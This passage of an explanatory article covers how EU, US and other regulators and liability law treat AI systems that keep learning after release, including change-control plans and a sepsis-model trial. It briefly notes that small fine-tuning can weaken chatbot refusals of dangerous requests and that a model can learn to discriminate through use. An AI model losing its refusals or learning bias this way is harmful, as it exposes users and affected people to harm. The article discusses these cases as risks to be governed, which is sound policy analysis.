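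Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Nobody yet knows how regulators will interpret the exemption for planned changes.

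### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval, and leaves models that keep learning in operation for later work.

An aircraft manufacturer can still learn from experience by collecting flight data, training a new version and applying for approval of the change. Pilots have to wait for improvements, but every aircraft of the same type has the software that the regulator examined. This approach makes sense where one mistake can be fatal and the same learned fault could affect a whole fleet. It would be much less suitable for a spam filter, because spammers change their wording every week.

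### "Substantially modified" chatbots

In the US, a company does not need a general safety approval before it releases a chatbot. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, instead requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, builds on the California law.

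SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is big enough to require a new report. Each developer therefore chooses its own standard, and many small updates could each fall below it. Measuring the total change since the last report would close this gap. It's uncertain whether the notes a chatbot builds up about one user would count as a modified version of the model.

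### Why compute is a weak measure of change

Lawmakers use the amount of computation in training, or compute, to identify powerful models because developers can estimate it before release and it singles out a few large companies. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original.

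Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

This is well below both the Californian and European thresholds. A customer who trains the model on another 100 million tokens adds 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the original amount. A rule based on compute would not cover training on this scale, though Qi and colleagues weakened refusals using only small data sets.

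Small models can also gain abilities. In an opinion piece for Mint, the Indian lawyer Rahul Matthan cites an experiment with SEAL, the method that lets a model write its own training examples. A model with a billion parameters went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70%. The researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with suitable training, so the result isn't evidence that small models can catch up with large ones in general. Still, it shows that training compute can be a poor guide to what a model will do after further learning.

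Continual learning is only one way a system can improve after its developer has finished training the model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, discuss several others that are already common. A user can let a model work on a problem for longer, connect it to tools or give it access to restricted data. In one comparison they cite, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

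Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, conclude that rules for models need support from rules for the systems built on them, the companies that supply them and the cloud services that run them. They don't propose abandoning tests before release. A model's abilities at release remain useful evidence because a better model still improves almost everything people build with it.

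In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an article for the website Lawfare, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that rules about models face a deeper problem if models change according to how each person uses them, because there will then be at least as many models as users. Like Barez, he warns that an audit before release could miss later changes. Some experts would rather regulate how companies behave, but he says this also becomes less effective if the important changes happen after the model has left the developer.

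Wilf-Townsend's argument is strongest for models that customers train on their own computers. When a company keeps every user's version on its own servers, it still decides what the updates can change, and regulators know whom to ask. He acknowledges that the outcome depends on who hosts the models and that continual learning may prove harmless. Regulators could also limit how developers let their models change, instead of examining every copy.

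### The right to a feed without profiling

Some laws let users opt out of personalisation. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommendation feed that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. China has required recommendation services to offer a similar choice since March 2022.

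The way a platform presents this choice affects how useful it is. Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice.

Switching off profiling changes what a person sees, but doesn't necessarily remove what the system has already learned. The platform may still count that person's clicks when working out which videos are popular, and a feed of popular videos can also have a feedback loop. The right to switch off profiling gives users some control over per-user adaptation but much less over shared adaptation.

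### Who pays for what a system learned?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. If a defect causes death, injury, damage to property or the loss of private data, the manufacturer must pay compensation even if it was not careless. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to continue learning after sale.

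A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, and the ability to supply updates counts as control. According to its introductory text, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

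If continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the introductory text treats the result as a new product from the date of the change. Most claims expire ten years after a product goes on the market, so the change restarts that period. Unless national law rules it out, a manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. That argument would be difficult to make about a chatbot that had stopped refusing dangerous requests, because studies of weakened refusals have already been published.

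Wilf-Townsend describes a case the directive would not settle. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent then uses it in a way that unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but probably understands the model least, while the developer, who understands it best, no longer controls what it learns. The directive doesn't cover discrimination alone as a kind of damage, so the clients would have to rely on anti-discrimination law.

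The AI Act might make the software company responsible, because a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. It is less clear whether the agent has modified the product just by using it.

Matthan would hold the deployer, the business that uses the model, responsible. He compares the developer to an electricity company, whose liability ends at the customer's meter. The developer would first have to build safeguards that survive continual learning. After that, deployers would be strictly liable for any harm, regardless of the precautions they took. He thinks this would stop businesses from using such models carelessly.

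The comparison with electricity is weak because a power company doesn't choose how its customers' appliances behave. An AI developer writes the update rule, decides what earns a reward and can limit what the model learns. Strict liability might make the insurance agent more careful about which product to buy, but it wouldn't give the agent a way to test whether the product had started to discriminate. Matthan's rule is more convincing for a hospital or law firm that runs the model on its own computers and chooses its training data, since the developer can't see or stop what happens there.

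### Can existing rules cover continual learning?

The argument for extending existing rules is that regulators already know how to approve a process as well as a finished product. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that change plans suit systems that learn because the plans accommodate new data while maintaining safety standards. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* similarly describes a US approach in which regulators expect medical AI to change and call for oversight throughout its use.

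Afdideh and colleagues tried to turn such a plan into rules that software can apply. They retrained a program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, over ten rounds. Their system rejected any version with a sensitivity below 0.65 and could send a version to clinicians for review if its sensitivity fell too far below the original's 0.723. One version scored 0.702 and went to review. The next scored lower, at 0.697, but the system approved it, so the decision did not depend on sensitivity alone. In the last round, the researchers deliberately corrupted the data, sensitivity dropped to 0.428, and the system rejected the update.

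The researchers designed the later rounds to produce particular decisions, so the trial shows mainly that the software can apply its rules. In a separate test with real data from two hospitals, it detected the difference between the hospitals in every batch of 500 or more patients, without false alarms. But it checks only for changes in the patients' data, so it would miss a change in how the same symptoms relate to the disease. Afdideh and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

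A developer could write a similar plan for CodeBot, the invented coding assistant. The plan might let CodeBot learn a customer's coding style but not change how it responds to requests for malware. After each update, the developer would test a copy of CodeBot with the same harmful requests used to test the original, and restore the earlier version if refusals fell below a fixed limit. The developer would not have to predict everything CodeBot might learn, just as the monitor's manufacturer doesn't have to predict the monitor's new weights.

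A plan can limit the results of learning without listing every cause, which partly answers the objection that plans cover only changes companies can foresee. But the plan's tests measure only what someone thought to include, which is a bigger problem for a chatbot than for a monitor with one narrow purpose.

Extending the rules to chatbots would also require new law in many places. An FDA change plan works because the manufacturer needs the agency's permission to sell the device and can lose that permission by ignoring the plan. A chatbot developer in California has to publish a report, but no regulator has to approve the model or its later changes. Lawmakers could require developers to publish a change plan with that report and to file a new report whenever they depart from the plan.
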